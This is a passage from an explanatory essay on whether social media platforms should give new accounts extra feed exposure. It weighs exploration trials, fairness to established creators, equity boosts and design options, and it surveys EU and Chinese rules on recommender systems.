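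Ben gives up much less than a day when his turn comes. If he sees 400 posts a day, 2% of them are trials, and each trial post scores 0.03 less than the post it replaces, the total score of his feed falls by about 0.5%. He can also leave, which gives the platform a reason to be careful. Kremer and colleagues describe how the navigation app Waze sometimes sends drivers along a route because it lacks information about that route, and has to limit how often it "sacrifices" them. Telling Ben about the trials and letting him opt out would answer most of what remains of Nozick's objection. But the appeal to fairness works only if the trial produces something for others to enjoy, so it doesn't apply to an equity boost, which produces no new information.

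### What established creators are owed

Velo may have spent years building an audience and may depend on the income from it. If X gives 5% of Velo's exposure to newcomers, Velo can fairly object that it did nothing to deserve the loss.

The strength of that complaint depends on X's reason for the change. If X is correcting a prediction, Velo loses only exposure it got by mistake. If X is running trials, Velo gives up a little exposure for trials like those that may have helped it start. If X is applying an equity boost, the complaint is strong, because Velo loses exposure that an accurate ranking would have given it.

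Even so, an account's claim to the audience it has earned is weaker than it seems. Some of Velo's audience came from the same compounding luck that held others back. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also points out that creators have little control over their reach in algorithmic feeds, and that a change devaluing one type of content could wipe out a creator at any time. Velo's strongest claim is to the people who chose to follow it. A platform can respect that claim by giving newcomers only places that would otherwise go to accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

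### Who picks the winners

A boost also gives the platform more power over who succeeds, and small changes can have large effects. In a simulation described in the same essay, a 10% cut in the chance of people seeing a post hardly affected its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The effect of a modest boost could be just as hard to predict.

Platforms already choose what to favour when they set the weight of a reply or a like, so refusing to boost newcomers wouldn't make the feed neutral. A fixed, public rule for boosting them is also less open to favouritism than a tool that staff use in secret.

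Still, outsiders could check some kinds of boost more easily than others. If X says a boost corrects a prediction, auditors can compare predicted and actual reply rates. If X says the boost is for exploration, they can count how many trial posts went on to succeed. But no data could show that an equity boost of 1.35 should have been 1.2, because the right size depends on how much the platform values newcomers for their own sake. Equity boosts are therefore the easiest kind to adjust for commercial or political reasons.

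### Whether anything justifies a lasting boost

If a platform has corrected its predictions and given every promising post a fair trial, most of the arguments for boosting new accounts no longer apply. There are still three possible reasons to keep boosting them.

One argument for extra exposure is that newcomers improve with practice. A trial measures how good a newcomer's videos are now, but another year of feedback might make them much better. The same argument appears in trade policy, where governments protect young industries until they can compete. John Stuart Mill accepted such protection only if it was temporary and the industry would eventually manage without it. Charles Bastable added that the later gains must outweigh the cost.

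If Ana's videos score 0.087 and replace ones that score 0.117, 5,000 extra impressions lose 150 points. If the practice raises her score to 0.127, her videos then earn 0.01 points more per impression than Velo's, and she needs 15,000 further impressions to recover the loss. If only one newcomer in ten improves that much, each one who does has to make up for the losses from ten boosts, which takes 150,000 impressions. A successful video account could get that many. But the experiments on creators found only slightly more posting and no clear gain in quality, and none followed newcomers for long enough to measure learning. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a temporary boost.

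Another possible reason to boost new accounts is that the platform values something the score leaves out, such as local news or lessons in Welsh. This can justify lasting extra exposure, but the platform should then raise the score of all such posts, including those from ten-year-old accounts.

Finally, one might think that everyone who posts deserves some audience, however small. This view is a consistent reason to guarantee a permanent minimum of exposure, and no experiment can refute it. But it applies equally to old accounts with no readers, so it isn't a reason to favor new ones. Showing someone's post to 50 people who scroll past it also probably doesn't give them much of a voice.

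There are reasonable arguments for giving new accounts a temporary boost, and for giving lasting help to certain kinds of post or to everyone, but there is no good argument for giving accounts a lasting boost just because they are new.

### Four accounts

Extra exposure is easy to justify for Ana. She is skilled and unknown, so the model probably underestimates her appeal and a trial has a good chance of succeeding. If her engagement rate turns out to match Velo's, she no longer needs special treatment. Velo will still have more followers, but those people chose to follow it.

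A film star who joined yesterday and already has 2 million followers is just as new. X has no record of how people respond to the star's posts, but the followers will provide one within minutes, and the star's fame elsewhere already gives the platform a good first estimate. A trial would therefore add almost nothing, and fairness doesn't call for one.

The potter with 300 followers after ten years isn't new. But if only a few hundred other people have ever seen the potter's work, the platform has as little evidence of its appeal as it has of Ana's. The potter may even be worse off, because a model can wrongly treat ten years of posts with few likes as evidence that people saw the work and didn't like it. Equal chances and discovery are then both reasons to give the potter a trial.

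The last account belongs to Marek, who joined on the same day as Ana and reviews energy drinks. The platform shows his videos to 2,000 people who like such reviews, and 2% of them engage, compared with 8% for Velo. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so bad luck can't explain the gap. If the viewers were well chosen, these videos have had a fair trial, and any further boost would be an equity boost. Marek's next videos might be better, so they should get small trials too, with a starting estimate that takes his record into account.

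Boosting accounts by age gives the wrong result for the star and the potter, and it treats Marek and Ana the same. It would be better to base the boost on how much the platform already knows about suitable viewers' responses to an account. Pinterest's category of under-explored posts is close to this. This rule is harder to explain to the public than a boost for new accounts, but it gives spammers less reason to keep opening new accounts.

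### Four ways to give newcomers exposure

Suppose 50 million people each see 400 posts a day, for a total of 20 billion impressions, and 200,000 people a day open accounts and start posting. The table compares a one-time trial, a permanent quota, a separate discovery feed and a setting that viewers control, which could be on or off by default. The figures are invented, but they show how the designs differ when sign-ups rise.

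| Design | Share of all impressions | Impressions per new account | If sign-ups rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time trial of 1,000 impressions | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 each, 10% of impressions |
| Permanent quota of 5%, shared by accounts under 90 days old | 5% | 5,000 | 500 each |
| Discovery feed, where 2% of people view 50 posts a day | 0.25% | 250 | 25 each |
| Setting off by default; 10% turn it on and get 5% newcomers | 0.5% | 500 | 50 each |
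| Setting on by default at 1%; 10% turn it off | 0.9% | 900 | 90 each |

The case for exploration best supports a one-time trial, because the trial ends once the platform has learned enough about the account. The platform still has to keep running trials as new people join. When sign-ups surge, as they might with AI-generated accounts, guaranteed trials take up a growing share of the feed.

A quota protects viewers from that, but its size doesn't depend on how much there is to learn. The platform has to fill the quota with posts like Marek's when few people join, and Ana's share may be too small for a fair trial when many do. A platform can combine the two by running trials under a cap and using the content of posts to decide which accounts get trials first.

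A separate discovery feed shows new accounts only to people who choose to see them. Few people are likely to visit it regularly, because they can stay in the main feed and enjoy whatever the visitors find. The people who do visit may also have unusual tastes, so an account's success with them may not predict its success elsewhere. A grid of thumbnails would be a poor format for such a feed, given what Saket and colleagues found at ShareChat.

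A setting has the same free-rider problem if it is off by default. Turning it on by default keeps most of the trial audience in the example and still lets Ben refuse. This seems the best compromise between discovery and viewers' choice if the setting is easy to find. But DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* warns that offering such controls may conflict with platforms' economic incentives.

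### What the law requires

The main EU rules on ranking require platforms to explain it. They don't entitle new accounts to an audience.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to set out in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. According to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10*, platforms must explain the parameters' relative importance but need not list every parameter. They would probably have to disclose a quota that took up 5% of the feed, but X might not have to disclose a trial place that it uses now and then. Verfassungsblog (2023) cautioned that whether Article 27 creates meaningful transparency would depend on how it was interpreted.

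If a platform offers a choice of rankings, it must make the choice easily accessible. Very large platforms must also offer an option that isn't based on profiling, assess the risks of their algorithms, give vetted researchers access to data and have an independent audit every year. The option without profiling may do little to help Ana reach Ben, because an obvious way to provide it is a chronological feed of the accounts a person follows, and he doesn't follow her.

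Article 5 of the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation has a similar rule on ranking. According to Pinsent Masons, the regulation is meant purely to protect business users, while the DSA mainly protects consumers. A bicycle shop that sells through a platform could rely on the rule, but someone like Ana, who posts repairs as a hobby, could not.

The European Commission has proposed repealing that regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still had no position a few days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the repeal was not yet law.

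Repealing the P2B Regulation would also be technically complicated, because the Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from it and would need changes first, as Göhsl (2026) notes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. A paper in the Netherlands' official publications (Officiële Bekendmakingen) argues for keeping several protections, including advance notice when a platform changes its terms. Small businesses would lose more from the repeal than hobbyists would.

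On 11 November 2026, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that it would ban all traders from designing online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That could affect a platform that hid or misleadingly worded its discovery setting. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act entered into force.

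China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, go further in regulating what platforms may promote. Companies must tell users about algorithmic recommendation and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. Users must be able to switch off algorithmic recommendation or choose an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics. Companies may not use algorithms to create fake accounts or likes, or to influence public opinion by manipulating rankings or recommending content excessively. A trial for new accounts is compatible with these rules, but a company whose algorithm can sway public opinion must register it with the authorities.
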